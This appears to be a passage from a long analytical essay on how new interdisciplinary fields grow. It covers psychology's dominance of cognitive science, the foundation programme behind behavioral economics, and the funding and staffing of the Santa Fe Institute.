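Earlier counts point the same way, though they used different samples and don't form a single series. Gentner looked at the first two issues of the journal in each decade and found that psychologists wrote about a quarter of the papers in 1978 and over half in 2008. In 2010 she warned that on this trend they would write all of them by 2038. Cooper's (2019) *Multidisciplinary Flux and Multiple Research Traditions Within Cognitive Science* used the disciplines that authors chose when they submitted a paper. Psychology appeared on 78.0% of submissions in 2002–2006 and 70.7% in 2015–2019, so it may have reached a plateau. Over the same period AI and computer science fell from 25.3% to 11.6%. Cooper's percentages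 add up to more than 100, so authors could evidently choose several disciplines, and the 70.7% includes submissions that also listed other disciplines.

Eleven commentaries on the article appeared in *Topics in Cognitive Science*, the society's second journal. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, rejected its verdict most firmly. They argue that the article's criteria do not reflect the true nature of the field, which they think is thriving in research and education. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* (2019) grants that the account of decline may be accurate but says that the field is still alive and well, on a path its founders did not foresee. These replies dispute what the numbers are supposed to measure but do not refute them, since a field can grow while one discipline comes to dominate it.

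Much of the dispute is about what the founders wanted. Gentner sent the article to Norman and Collins and asked whether the field was meant to have a cohesive subject, complementary methods and integrated theories. Norman replied that he had never expected a single coherent view of cognition and that no discipline has one. Collins had not thought about the question and doubted that the other founders had. Cooper agrees that many early researchers never intended to build one coherent field. But these are memories from forty years later, and Norman and Collins founded a journal, while other people designed Sloan's programme. Miller, who helped to design that programme, wrote in 2003 of an "original dream of a unified science" that he still could not resist. The founders seem to have disagreed, and the charge that the field failed applies only to those who wanted a unified science.

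Núñez and his co-authors also borrowed a standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged a research programme partly by whether its members share a hard core of unquestioned assumptions. Schunn objects in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?* (2019) that philosophers of Lakatos's time worked mainly from the history of physics. Cognitive psychologists still disagree about whether people forget because memories decay or because other memories interfere, a question that goes back to the 1880s, yet nobody concludes that cognitive psychology does not exist. Robert Goldstone accepts in *Becoming cognitive science* (2019) that the field may lack a hard core, but he thinks it has a coherent subject, namely what minds are, where they come from and how they work.

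The objections to the measurements are more useful for deciding what became of the field, and those to the citation analysis are serious. Núñez and his co-authors used hierarchical clustering, which sorts journals onto the branches of a tree. Schunn argues that a field drawing on several disciplines should connect to several branches at once, which a tree cannot show. Psychologists also tend to cite psychology, so the citation analysis partly repeats the evidence from affiliations. Even so, Schunn sees the field's core journals in these clusters moving closer together and away from the traditional cognitive psychology journals, which we would not expect if psychology were absorbing the field.

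Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, adds that anthropologists publish many of their results in books. Her example is an anthropological article that *Cognitive Science* published in 2008. More than half of its 51 references were to anthropology, but only two of those were to articles in anthropology journals. A count of journal citations would miss nearly all of the anthropology references, which is one reason citations are the weakest of the four indicators.

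The affiliation data are stronger evidence. Bender warns that a department's name is a rough guide to a person's training, since anthropologists who study cognition often end up working outside anthropology. She also estimates that psychology has between ten and a hundred times as many potential contributors as anthropology, so psychologists would outnumber anthropologists in any journal that accepted both on equal terms. Both points weaken the claim that the journal has pushed anthropologists out. Even so, most authors work in psychology departments, which decide whether to keep them.

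The faculty data cover only four departments. Johns Hopkins leans towards linguistics, Rensselaer towards psychology and the Central European University towards neuroscience. Schunn offers a different explanation for these differences, which is that small departments competing for students have good reason to specialise. That explains the variety well enough, but not why psychology is over-represented overall.

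The curriculum data are the best evidence that the field has no disciplinary home. They cover every institution in North America that awarded the bachelor's degree, and Bender, who challenges the citation and affiliation data, accepts this indicator. Psychologists would also struggle to name a settled foundational curriculum, as Schunn points out, but psychology departments teach their own courses and hire people to teach them, while many cognitive science programmes get much of their teaching from other departments. Núñez and his colleagues kept to their position in *For the Sciences They Are A-Changin'* (2020), again stressing the lack of a common curriculum.

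In a later, broader count, *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science* (Abburu and Mukherjee, 2024) compares 9,386 papers published from 2012 to 2022 in *Cognitive Science*, the journal *Cognition* and the society's conference proceedings with 3,410 articles in two leading psychology journals. Psychology departments supplied 57% of first authors in the two cognitive science journals and 50% in the proceedings, compared with 59% in *Psychological Science*, a flagship psychology journal.

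Only 59% of first authors in a psychology journal count as working in psychology, so the measure misses many psychologists, partly because Abburu and Mukherjee put mixed departments such as "psychological and brain sciences" in a separate category. The 57% should therefore be compared with this 59%, and on that comparison the journals of the two fields look almost the same. Computer science and linguistics contributed around 10% each to *Cognitive Science* and the proceedings, and in some years anthropology and education contributed nothing.

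The topics overlap too, although this evidence is weaker. Eight of the ten most common keywords in the cognitive science journals were also in psychology's top ten, and the exceptions were computational modelling and language acquisition. But those ten make up only about 6% of all keywords in the cognitive science journals, so we can't infer much about the rest from this overlap. Alaşehir's doctoral thesis, *Bilişsel Bilimde Disiplinlerarasılık* ("Interdisciplinarity in Cognitive Science"), compared the wording of whole texts and instead found balanced engagement with psychology, philosophy, linguistics and computer science.

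Both results can be true, because a psychologist can write about grammar and build computer models. Gentner says that cognitive science made it acceptable for psychologists to propose theories of internal mental structures and test them with elaborate models. If so, some of the growth in psychology's share comes from psychologists who took up these methods. The field's content remains more mixed than its workforce. This fits Li Vigni's guess that cognitive science is a scientific platform, although psychology now supplies most of the people on it.

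Training may keep cognitive scientists attached to older disciplines. Rosenbloom and Forbus (2019) recommend that students become world-class in at least one discipline's methods and gain a working knowledge of others. This is sound advice for someone like Ruth, since hardly any cognitive science department could hire her. It also means that each new generation will belong to an older discipline first.

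Editors and referees have more room to change things. Goel (2019), in *A Cognitive Reformation*, agrees that cognitive psychology now dominates the field and proposes reforms, based partly on his experience of the society's 2019 conference. Gentner wants referees to stop insisting that every paper include an experiment on human subjects, a rule that suits psychologists and turns away people who build computer models or analyse large collections of text. The editors of *Topics in Cognitive Science* invite proposals from outside the mainstream, and Bender found that 55 of the 442 articles in its themed collections, about 12%, dealt with anthropology, culture or anthropological methods. She acknowledges that this share reflects the editors' effort more than the field's membership. Editors can do less to attract computer scientists, because many AI researchers now work in industry on projects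 that do not require them to think about the nature of cognition.

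## Behavioral economics and its two foundations

Sloan's programme in economics began in the early 1980s with Eric Wanner, a psychologist who wanted to apply cognitive science to economic decisions. The Russell Sage Foundation, a private American funder of social science, later joined it. Economics has since absorbed the field, and behavioral economists hold posts in leading departments and publish in the discipline's leading journals. Wanner's money is easy to trace, but it is much harder to tell how much of this success it caused.

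Economists usually assume that people know what they want, judge probabilities correctly and choose the best option. Behavioral economists try to make these assumptions more realistic so that the theory predicts better. Angner and Loewenstein (2006) point out in *Behavioral Economics* that economists stopped drawing on psychology fairly recently. Adam Smith and his successors wrote freely about pleasure, sympathy and folly. Economists dropped mental states from their theory between the mid-1930s and the mid-1950s, largely because nobody could observe them directly.

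### Before the first grant

George Katona, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, was using the term "behavioral economics" by 1947. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, who helped to run the 1958 RAND institute on simulating thought, argued that people have "bounded rationality", meaning that they cannot work out the best option and so settle for one that is good enough. Svorenčík and Truc (2022), in *A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications*, describe Katona's and Simon's work and that of several other groups as "old" behavioral economics, and say that these groups never formed one community. Michigan alone had four programmes linking economics and psychology in the 1950s and 1960s, and they worked largely separately.

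In the 1970s, Kahneman and Tversky instead accepted the economists' theory as an account of how people ought to choose, and ran experiments to find where people departed from it. In their prospect theory, published in the economics journal *Econometrica* in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. Suppose someone offers you a coin toss in which you win $110 or lose $100. On average you would gain $5. But if losses weigh twice as much as gains, the toss is worth 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −45 to you, and you refuse.

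Richard Thaler, an untenured economist at the University of Rochester's business school, had been listing things people did that economic theory ruled out. When he learned that Kahneman and Tversky would both be at Stanford in 1977–78, he talked his way into a visiting post nearby. Kahneman was a fellow at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, and according to the center's own history, he and Thaler taught each other their disciplines on long walks. Thaler decided that year to stake his career on behavioral economics.

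By 1982 the field had a theory published in a leading journal, an economist committed to developing it, two new journals and a new society, the Society for the Advancement of Behavioral Economics (SABE). No foundation had a programme for the field yet.

### Wanner's programme

Wanner had taught psychology at Harvard and then edited a cognitive science series at Harvard University Press, with Kahneman and Tversky on its advisory board. He joined Sloan in 1982. Over a drink at a cognitive science conference that year, he asked the two psychologists how a foundation could bring psychology and economics together. According to Kahneman's answer, which the Russell Sage Foundation reproduces in an account of its own role, nobody could honestly spend a lot of money on such a project. Kahneman also thought it futile to support psychologists who wanted to influence economics, and advised Wanner to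 look for economists who were willing to be influenced.

Wanner's first grant followed this advice. It paid for Thaler to spend 1983–84 with Kahneman at the University of British Columbia.

The programme's start date depends on what one counts. The first grant was in 1983, and archival historians date the programme from 1984, when Sloan set it up under the name of behavioral economics. The Russell Sage Foundation's programme page gives 1986, the year Wanner became the foundation's president and brought the project with him, so 1986 is the start of the joint programme. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *Daniel Kahneman and Richard Thaler on the Beginning of Behavioral Economics*, Kahneman says the grant to Thaler came from Russell Sage, but Wanner was still at Sloan when he made it. Sloan withdrew in 1989, and Russell Sage ran the programme alone until closing it in 1992.

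At first Sloan meant to support both Simon's approach and Kahneman and Tversky's. According to Svorenčík and Truc, who worked from the foundations' archives, Kahneman and Tversky's approach had become dominant by 1985. *Behavioral economics*, a set of research notes on the field's history, includes extracts from a letter Simon sent Wanner in January 1986. Simon complained that the programme took too seriously the economists' habit of putting models before evidence, and that economists had ignored a large body of evidence for years. Wanner's choice between the two approaches may have mattered more than the size of his grants. From then on, the money went mainly to critics who were willing to argue on economists' terms.

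Russell Sage spent a small sum on behavioral economics, $8.3 million between 1986 and about 2011, or roughly $330,000 a year. The McDonnell and Pew foundations' programme in cognitive neuroscience cost about twelve times as much a year in its first three years. In its first eight years, the behavioral economics programme made 60 research awards, brought three groups of visiting scholars to Russell Sage, and set up working groups on finance, economic sociology, and how people weigh the present against the future.

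In 1992 Russell Sage's trustees replaced the programme with something cheaper. Participants elected a committee, the Behavioral Economics Roundtable, which began with $100,000 a year. Its first ten members included Kahneman, Tversky, Thaler and the economists George Akerlof, Thomas Schelling and Robert Shiller. In his letter announcing the change, Wanner wrote that the trustees wanted to develop the field's implications for social policy. But the members could spend the money largely as they liked, and they decided to train young researchers. Thaler later explained that he had avoided policy because he wanted economists to see the field as scientific rather than political. The work that led to *Nudge*, his 2008 book with Cass Sunstein on steering people's choices without restricting them, began only in the late 1990s.

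The training was a summer camp, which Kahneman suggested. He, Thaler and the economist Colin Camerer organised the first one in 1994. About thirty PhD students and junior faculty spent two weeks living together and learning from the field's leading researchers. There were few rules, but everyone had to come to lunch. "I was a big believer in lunch," Wanner says in Behavioral Scientist's *What the Founding of Behavioral Economics Teaches Us*. He thought it would keep people talking and stop them from wandering off. Most universities did not yet teach the subject, so the camps gave students a course and a group of colleagues that their own departments could not.

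The Roundtable, which lasted until 2013, also gave small grants to young researchers and published a book series. Russell Sage continued to make larger awards, such as $121,210 to the economist Matthew Rabin in 1997 to write a textbook, according to the foundation's *Psychology and Economics*. Svorenčík and Truc note that the Roundtable acted as a gatekeeper as well as a promoter. A small committee chose the students and the grants, so it also had a large say in what counted as behavioral economics.

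### A small group with a sense of mission

In *A sense of mission* (2012), the historian Floris Heukelom argues that Wanner's careful management mattered more than the programme's money, because it gave Kahneman, Tversky, Thaler and their associates the feeling that they were changing the direction of economics. As American foundations often did, Wanner chose a few scientists and stayed with them until they succeeded. He also balanced economists and psychologists on the advisory committee and among the people he invited, so that neither side felt the other was in charge.

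There is some reason to think this helped. At a conference in Chicago in the mid-1980s, economists who believed in efficient markets attacked the new work so harshly that Wanner later remembered some of the papers as brutal. A committed funder and regular meetings with allies are useful to people who expect that kind of reception. But Thaler already had a sense of mission in 1978, and Heukelom himself says the programme built on missionary feelings present in both disciplines. He also allows that luck may have played a part, since Wanner was in the right place at the right time.

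Heukelom rejects the idea that the field would have developed anyway, because it overlooks how hard Wanner and his colleagues worked and because they paid for research that the usual funders would not support. The second reason is stronger because it at least suggests that some projects would otherwise have gone without money, whereas their effort shows only what they were trying to do.

### Pages and posts

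Kahneman and Tversky's article on prospect theory had shown how to get economists' attention. They had their main ideas early, then spent years preparing the paper for *Econometrica*, and amused themselves by imagining an ambitious graduate student looking for flaws. Kahneman thinks the identical paper would have had little effect on economics if it had appeared in *Psychological Review*. In his view, every social science has ritual tests of competence, and prospect theory passed the economists' test because it was a formal theory.

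The group kept writing for the same readers and refused to start its own journal. The Russell Sage Foundation's reading list includes papers in four of the top five economics journals: *Econometrica* (1979), the *Journal of Political Economy* (1990), the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* (1997) and the *American Economic Review* (1999).

SABE's members, who included many Europeans and kept the older traditions alive, relied more on specialised journals. In 1984 Sloan paid for the first conference on behavioral economics, which SABE sponsored. But the society stopped operating in 1988, and when others revived it in 1992, none of the well-known figures from the Sloan and Russell Sage group took part. By then its *Journal of Behavioral Economics* had become the *Journal of Socio-Economics*. Both groups used the same label, and the one that published in mainstream journals became dominant. This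 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of publishing strategy, because SABE's members also disagreed more with mainstream economics and with one another.

Thaler reached a wider audience through his "Anomalies" column in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which the American Economic Association publishes for economists of every specialty. He wrote fourteen columns between 1987 and 1991 and a few more later. A typical column described behavior that standard theory could not explain and discussed possible alternatives. In Bhide's *Richard Thaler & Co*, Camerer and two other behavioral economists call the column critical in persuading economists that their theory needed repair.

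The first column was about the January effect, a tendency for share prices to rise in that month. In an efficient market the effect shouldn't last, because traders who knew about it would buy in December and drive prices up early. Kahneman, Thaler and Wanner had decided in 1985 to promote research on financial markets because economists regarded these as the most efficient markets. A bias that survived there would be hard to dismiss as something that appears only in the laboratory.

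Finance also had better data than the laboratory, with hundreds of thousands of share prices to analyse instead of a few hundred answers to a questionnaire. Believers in efficient markets had already built the databases and models of how much a share ought to earn for its risk. The behavioral researchers used both to look for returns that the models could not explain. From 1991 Thaler and Shiller ran workshops on behavioral finance at the National Bureau of Economic Research, with money from Russell Sage, and leading journals later published many of the papers. Amar Bhidé, who regularly attended in the 1990s, recalls that much of the argument was about whether the extra returns were only a reward for extra risk. He thinks such arguments cannot be settled, because people can always disagree about what counts as risk.

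Heukelom's doctoral thesis, *Kahneman and Tversky and the making of behavioral economics* (2009), describes the same sequence, in which the psychologists' work entered economics through finance in the 1980s and broadened in the 1990s. Saving was one of the next subjects. In a 1997 paper David Laibson, who had been to the summer camp, used a small change to the standard formula for weighing the present against the future:

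$$U = u_0 + \beta\,(\delta u_1 + \delta^2 u_2 + \delta^3 u_3 + \dots)$$

Here *u*₀ is a person's satisfaction now, *u*₁ is their satisfaction in the next period, and so on. δ is the ordinary discount for each further period of delay, and β is an extra discount on everything in the future. Suppose that β is 0.7 and δ is 1, and that joining a savings plan takes 8 units of effort in the month you join and brings 10 units of benefit the month after. If you join today, the effort counts as 8 and the benefit as only 0.7 × 10 = 7, so you put it off. If you join next month, the effort counts today as only 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 and the benefit still as 7, so you intend to do it then. But when next month comes, the effort counts as 8 again and the benefit as 7, so you put it off again.

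If β is 1, you join at once and the formula is the one economists had always used. They could therefore adopt the new model without giving up the old one, and estimate β from data on saving. *Behavioral Economics* (2023), a report by a National Academies expert committee, judged that field studies of finance and saving were very important to the field's success.

Behavioral economists also did not need new kinds of faculty positions, because their work fitted specialties that economics departments already had, such as finance, labour economics and macroeconomics. Hiring committees could therefore judge candidates by the usual journals. Thaler moved from Rochester to Cornell and then to Chicago, while Camerer worked at Caltech and Rabin at Berkeley. Of those who had attended the camps, Laibson and Sendhil Mullainathan became professors at Harvard and Terrance Odean at Berkeley. By 2002 Rabin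 could point to recent hirings and tenure decisions in top US departments as a sign of acceptance. Because such universities train many of the professors other universities hire, a few posts there helped the field more than many posts elsewhere would have.

Behavioral economics gained formal recognition late. The *Journal of Economic Literature*, whose subject codes economists use to classify their papers, gave the field its own code only in 2008. In his 2016 presidential address to the American Economic Association, *Behavioral Economics*, Thaler (2016) denied that the field's rise had been a revolution. Economics has still not fully absorbed the field. The NOMIS Foundation's *Attentional and Perceptual Foundations of Economic Behavior*, a research project for 2018–2022, notes that many departments had given the subject a smaller place in their core courses than its influence warranted,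 and that macroeconomists made little use of it.

### What psychologists lost

When economists took up the psychologists' findings, they also took over judging which ones were sound. Psychologists had found that many people prefer a bet with a high chance of a small prize to a bet with a small chance of a large one, yet ask a higher price to sell the second bet. Standard theory rules out this "preference reversal". In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the result. The thirteen explanations they considered included that the subjects had no money at stake, and that the experimenters were psychologists, who had a reputation for deceiving their subjects. They ran the experiment outside psychology with real payments and still found the reversals.

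The psychologists' result prevailed, but their methods did not. Experimental economists have since treated paying participants and not deceiving them as requirements for a proper experiment. Many economists continued to distrust the questionnaires about imaginary choices that Kahneman and Tversky had mostly used in the 1970s.

Psychological theory also became less important as the field moved into finance. Bhidé found that financial economists in both camps cared more about sound statistics than about why investors behaved as they did, and Thaler sometimes offered no explanation for the anomalies he reported. Some psychologists thought economists were taking credit for their work. The psychologist Lee Ross described behavioral economics as "social psychology with a name change for business reasons", according to his friend Richard Nisbett.

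Even the name "behavioral economics" leaves out psychology. Wanner later thought the field should have been called "cognitive economics", and Loewenstein wanted "psychological economics" but lost the argument to Thaler. Much of the field's history depends on participants' memories, which can be wrong. In *Building and Defining Behavioral Economics* (Heukelom, 2011), Loewenstein dates the discussion with Thaler to 1994, during a year the group spent together at CASBS, but the group was there in 1997–98, and Sloan had been using the name since 1984.

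The psychologists had agreed to much of this in advance. Kahneman had told Wanner to support economists, and he later gave Thaler and six younger economists most of the credit for the work of joining the two disciplines. Psychologists did gain something, since Kahneman won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics and economists now accept psychology as a source of evidence. But Svorenčík and Truc see no sign in the citations that the disciplines are close to merging. Sociologists gained less, although economic sociology was one of the programme's first three working groups. Economists who draw on sociology now form a separate subfield with its own journals.

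### Would it have happened anyway?

Many accounts of the programme come from people with a stake in it. Russell Sage's history quotes Camerer, who helped run the first camp and sat on the Roundtable, calling the foundation's spending, dollar for dollar, "the best social-science investment any foundation has ever made". Sloan gave a grant for the National Academies study to mark the field's fortieth anniversary, according to the Sloan Foundation's *National Academy of Sciences*. Svorenčík and Truc wrote their history for that study's committee, but they worked from the archives and report the gatekeeping and Sloan's early interest in Simon, neither of which reflects well on the funders.

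*Behavioral Science and its Social Problems* (Valasek, 2022) is the most critical account. It draws on the Russell Sage archive and interviews by Chad Valasek, a sociologist who once worked as a research assistant to behavioral economists. He objects that histories of the field celebrate "great men" and leave out assistants like him, who helped with over two dozen experiments and received no publication credit. This focus also matters for the causal question, because a history that follows a few famous friends will tend to credit whoever paid for them to meet.

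Simon's group offers a rough comparison, since it also had patrons.

| | Simon's group at Carnegie | Kahneman, Tversky and Thaler's group |
|---|---|---|
| Outside money | Ford Foundation and US Office of Naval Research | Sloan and Russell Sage foundations |
| First Nobel Prize in economics | 1978 | 2002 |
| Theory of rational choice | Rejected it | Kept it as a standard for how people ought to choose |
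| How economists saw the errors | Random, so they cancel out | Predictable, so they do not |
| Organised training for newcomers | None comparable | Summer camps from 1994 |
| State of economic theory at the time | Growing confidence | Difficulties in several subfields |

Patronage and prestige were evidently not enough. The comparison can't tell us which of the other differences mattered most, since they all changed together.

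One rival explanation is that the results were strong. *Three explanations for the Kahneman-Tversky programme of the 1970s* (Heukelom, 2012) attributes the psychologists' success to friendly criticism, a new type of experiment and examples that readers could try on themselves. All three were in place before Wanner made a grant. Grether and Plott also did not need a foundation programme to confirm a result they had hoped to explain away.

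Another explanation is that economists were ready to listen. In the 1980s some of their central theories were in trouble, and by the end of the decade the discipline was turning towards empirical work. Simon had criticised economics when economists were surer of themselves. This would explain why his criticism failed and the same kind of criticism succeeded a generation later, although behavioral economists helped to bring about this turn.

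Senior economists seem to have protected behavioral economics more than they founded it, which only partly fits Frickel and Gross's proposition about discontented senior scholars. Akerlof, Schelling and Shiller gave the Roundtable authority, much as the proposition would suggest, but Thaler, who did the most to start the movement, had no tenure at the time.

The field's later growth shows that it did not need large grants from the two foundations. In *Maps of behavioral economics*, Jensen and colleagues report that publications rose sharply from the mid-2000s, more than ten years after the original programme closed. Much bigger funders arrived later still. By 2019 the US National Institutes of Health had awarded $15 million to projects that mentioned nudges, more than Russell Sage had spent on the whole field in 25 years. The foundations probably did not create behavioral economics, but they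 may have helped it succeed sooner and determined which version succeeded.

The camps are the most likely place where a small sum made a large difference, because they reached students when they were choosing a subject. The economist Justin Wolfers, who attended one, says that the young economists there did good research much sooner as a result, and that all of them are now professors. But students who give up two weeks of a summer for an unfashionable subject are already keen on it, and many of them came from strong departments. A comparison with the applicants Russell Sage rejected, similar to the study of Russian medical researchers, would show how much the camps added.

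## Complexity science and the Santa Fe Institute

Behavioral economists found posts in economics departments, whereas the founders of the Santa Fe Institute, a private research centre in New Mexico, set out in 1984 to build a new kind of graduate school without departments. They thought universities were badly equipped to help new fields grow. They raised only a tiny part of the money they wanted, but the institute became the main centre of complexity science. It is still running four decades later, though it offers few long-term jobs and no degrees.

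Luis Bettencourt, whose epidemic model of new fields is itself an example of complexity science, was a professor there in the mid-2010s.

### What the founders hoped for

George Cowan was a chemist who had worked on the atomic bomb and then become a senior scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the weapons laboratory near Santa Fe. In the early 1980s he sat on the White House Science Council, whose members often struggled with the broad problems put to them. *Review of the Santa Fe Institute* (Dillon, 2001), a Harvard working paper based on a week's visit and 12 interviews, reports that Cowan blamed specialisation for this.

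In 1982 Cowan began weekly discussions with senior colleagues at Los Alamos. According to German's *Conception to birth*, the institute's own history, they came to favour an institute that would award PhDs and have renowned scholars as its faculty. Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate in physics who joined the group in 1983, gave a practical reason for having no departments: a physicist and a biologist who wanted to work together had to ask either the physics department or the biology department for money.

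The founders agreed on the institute's form before they had a subject. Some wanted to study AI, others cognitive science or biology. In the autumn of 1984, with $50,000 from the MacArthur and Carnegie foundations, they held two workshops and asked leading scientists what interested them. About 90% of those invited came. Several speakers described how simple parts can together produce behaviour that is hard to predict from the parts. The founders chose "complexity" as their theme and, Dillon reports, deliberately left its meaning vague so that many subjects would fit. The institute brought scattered researchers together after it was founded, whereas cognitive science had a network of researchers before it had Sloan's money.

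Gell-Mann wanted an endowment of $300 million, which he called "3 units". A vision statement from 1984 put the need at about $250 million. The sociologist Li Vigni found a plan for $230 million in the institute's archives. The plan set aside $80 million for forty chairs, $60 million to hire a hundred scientists, and $20 million for laboratories, offices and teaching.

The institute's actual budget was $83,000 in 1985 and $97,000 in 1986. Most gifts were between $1,000 and $5,000, and many came from board members. Its first headquarters were a post office box, a drawer in Cowan's desk and a telephone in a founder's bedroom.

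### A banker with a question

Three patrons rescued the institute in 1986 and 1987. Cowan knew the head of research at the US Department of Energy through the White House council, and the department agreed to pay $250,000 a year for four years. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research, was harder to persuade. David Pines, a physicist and one of the founders, recalls that a former governor of New Mexico asked the NSF's director at a dinner how experts who funded only research they knew could ever support anything new. The director then matched the Energy Department's grant.

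The third patron was John Reed of Citicorp. The bank had lost heavily on investments in Latin America, and Reed wanted to know why its economists had not foreseen the losses. In 1986 he met one of the institute's board members by chance at the Russell Sage Foundation. After a day of discussion in Santa Fe, he paid for a two-week workshop in 1987 with ten economists and ten scientists. The physicists questioned the economists hard about their devotion to mathematical models and their belief that economies settle into equilibrium.

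Reed then committed $1 million over four years to an economics programme under Brian Arthur, a Stanford economist who became the institute's first resident fellow. The founders had also tried to build research networks on immunology, proteins, AI and cognition, but German quotes Pines as saying they "never got there". Economics, which had a patron with a question of his own, became the institute's first formal research programme. Money was probably not the only reason, because economics also had Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate who helped lead the workshop and could attract other leading economists.

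The Energy Department, the NSF and Citicorp together gave the Santa Fe Institute about $750,000 a year. This was more than twice what Russell Sage spent annually on behavioral economics, and probably most of the institute's budget, which had passed $1 million by 1988.

### Who pays for the institute

The table combines the early budgets that German and Li Vigni report with the tax filings in ProPublica's *Santa Fe Institute*.

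| Year | Budget or expenses | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $83,000 | |
| 1986 | $97,000 | |
| 1988 | Over $1 million | |
| Early 2000s | About $12 million | |
| 2019 | $12.5 million | $10.3 million |
| 2020 | $10.5 million | $12.3 million |
| 2021 | $12.0 million | $57.8 million |
| 2022 | $15.4 million | $11.4 million |
| 2023 | $16.7 million | $9.2 million |
| 2024 | $17.0 million | $51.8 million |

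The institute grew more than a hundredfold in about fifteen years and then levelled off. Consumer prices have risen by roughly 70% since the early 2000s, so it probably spends less in real terms than it did then. Its income is also very uneven. It received 72% of its 2019–2024 revenue in two years, 2021 and 2024, and spent more than it received in three of the other four. At the end of 2024 it had net assets of $84.4 million, about a third of the endowment set out in the 1984 vision statement, before adjusting for forty years of inflation.

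The mix of funders has changed too. Around 1988 the two government agencies supplied up to half of the budget. In 2012 more than 65% of the money came from over 300 private donors, according to Vittitow's *Soup to nuts* (2013). ProcurementExpress' *Audit 366632* records that the institute spent $803,341 of federal awards in 2024, which is less than 5% of its expenses.

It is hard to tell how much the institute depends on a few donors. Grantable's *Santa Fe Institute*, a summary of grantmakers' tax filings, lists $8.9 million from 42 foundations and other grantmakers between 2019 and 2025. The McKinnon Family Foundation gave the most, $2.8 million. The James S. McDonnell Foundation, which had helped to launch cognitive neuroscience, gave $1.2 million, and the Sloan Foundation gave about $580,000. But the institute received about $134 million in contributions from 2019 to 2024, so these grants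 make up less than 7% of the total. Most of the rest probably came from individuals, and the two exceptional years suggest that a few gifts were very large, so funding could be highly concentrated even with 300 donors.

Some large donors have close ties to the institute's leadership. Bill Miller endowed the professorship that the institute's president holds, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Bill Miller III*. Ian McKinnon, who with his wife gave $3 million for workshops and working groups, became chair of the board in 2025. Private donors gave the founders the independence they wanted from government agencies, but a president who relies on them has to keep a small number of wealthy people interested.

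### Working there without tenure

When Dillon visited in 2001, the institute had about 15 full-time scientists, no tenured posts and more than a hundred visitors a year. Most residents stayed no more than a few years. The largest group of associates was, and still is, the external faculty, who hold posts at universities elsewhere and come back for short stays. By 2012 there were more than a hundred of them at 75 institutions in 16 countries. The Santa Fe Institute (2023) announced newcomers including a sociologist from Los Angeles, a biologist from Princeton and a molecular bioscientist from Northwestern.

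Dillon profiles three researchers for whom this arrangement worked out differently. James Crutchfield had a physics post at Berkeley, where senior colleagues told him he was too broad and must choose between theory and experiment. In Santa Fe he could work full time on the mix of physics, biology and computer science that interested him, and he eventually moved there. Mark Newman, another physicist, studied networks of scientific collaborators and patterns of extinction in the fossil record. After five years at the institute, he was sorry that his time was almost up. Ricard Solé visited the institute while keeping his university post in Barcelona, where he led a complex systems group.

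Solé's arrangement is the safest, but it is open only to people who already have a job. The institute also offers fellowships of up to three years to new PhDs, who face the same problem as Ruth, the hypothetical cognitive scientist, when the fellowship ends. A physicist who has spent three years modelling how opinions spread must convince a physics department that the work contains enough physics. Li Vigni thinks such people may have trouble finding a permanent job, and he treats this as the clearest sign that complexity science is not a discipline.

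The risk is plausible, but these studies don't include a count of how many former fellows found permanent posts. Li Vigni relies partly on research into other interdisciplinary fields. Dillon's three scientists had all done well, but he met them because the institute had selected them. The institute asks applicants for resident posts to have "outstanding academic credentials in their own fields", according to one of its advertisements. A fellowship there could therefore help a strong physicist who wants to return to physics and harm someone whose work fits no department. Separating these effects would require tracking every fellow's later career and comparing it with those of similar young scientists who went elsewhere.

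In 2001 the institute's researchers were arguing about whether to offer tenure. Those in favour thought more stability would allow longer and better collaborations. Their opponents thought the institute was productive because new people constantly arrived, and feared that tenure would make it rigid. Either way, the institute relied on university departments to train its scientists, judge their early work and employ most of them afterwards.

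### Why complexity scientists work on computers

Most complexity institutes have no laboratories. Their researchers write simulations, such as agent-based models, in which a programmer gives simple rules to thousands of imaginary traders, animals or voters and watches what they do together. Historians have usually attributed this reliance on simulation to the spread of cheap computers, and complexity scientists to the nature of their subject. In his 2025 article, based on the Santa Fe Institute's archives and on interviews, Li Vigni argues that neither explanation is enough. Biologists and sociologists had long studied complex systems without relying only on computers. One laboratory near Paris combines simulations with microscope images of developing embryos, so the subject does not rule out experiments.

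He gives three causes. The founders were mostly physicists, used to looking for simple mathematical rules behind complicated phenomena. They raised too little money for the laboratories that the institute's articles of incorporation had provided for. The third cause was a quarrel with the neighbours.

In 1993 the institute wanted to buy a house in the residential hills above Santa Fe. Some residents wrote to the newspapers objecting to the traffic, the loss of green space and the possible resale of the building if the institute ran out of money. A few suspected that it was a government think tank. Others wrote in support, and the city approved the purchase on conditions that included a ban on laboratories. The institute's vice-president assured the city that its experiments were done only on whiteboards and computers.

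The ban probably mattered least of the three causes. The institute had already run for nine years without laboratories, and Daniel Stein, a physicist who worked there in its early years, told Li Vigni that an experimental programme would have cost far more than the founders could raise. The founders were also drawn to computers from the start. One of them recalled that their first discussions were about supercomputers, and the first fellows included computational biologists and economists. Even the $230 million plan gave laboratories only a share of $20 million, and Gell-Mann expected to leave the most expensive experiments to other institutions. Li Vigni suggests that full funding might have produced a different field, with other disciplines and methods. Judging by the founders' plans, it would probably have included some experiments, but theorists would still have led it.

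His argument is more convincing about how the field spread. A complexity institute needs little more than offices, visitors and computing time. In 2013 the Santa Fe Institute replaced its computing cluster for $50,000. A university or a group of enthusiasts could copy this model during a period of austerity, when they could not have built a campus of laboratories. Lack of money thus made the institute easier to imitate, but the imitators have the same shortage of permanent jobs, since most of them also have few residents.

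### A meeting point for people with other jobs

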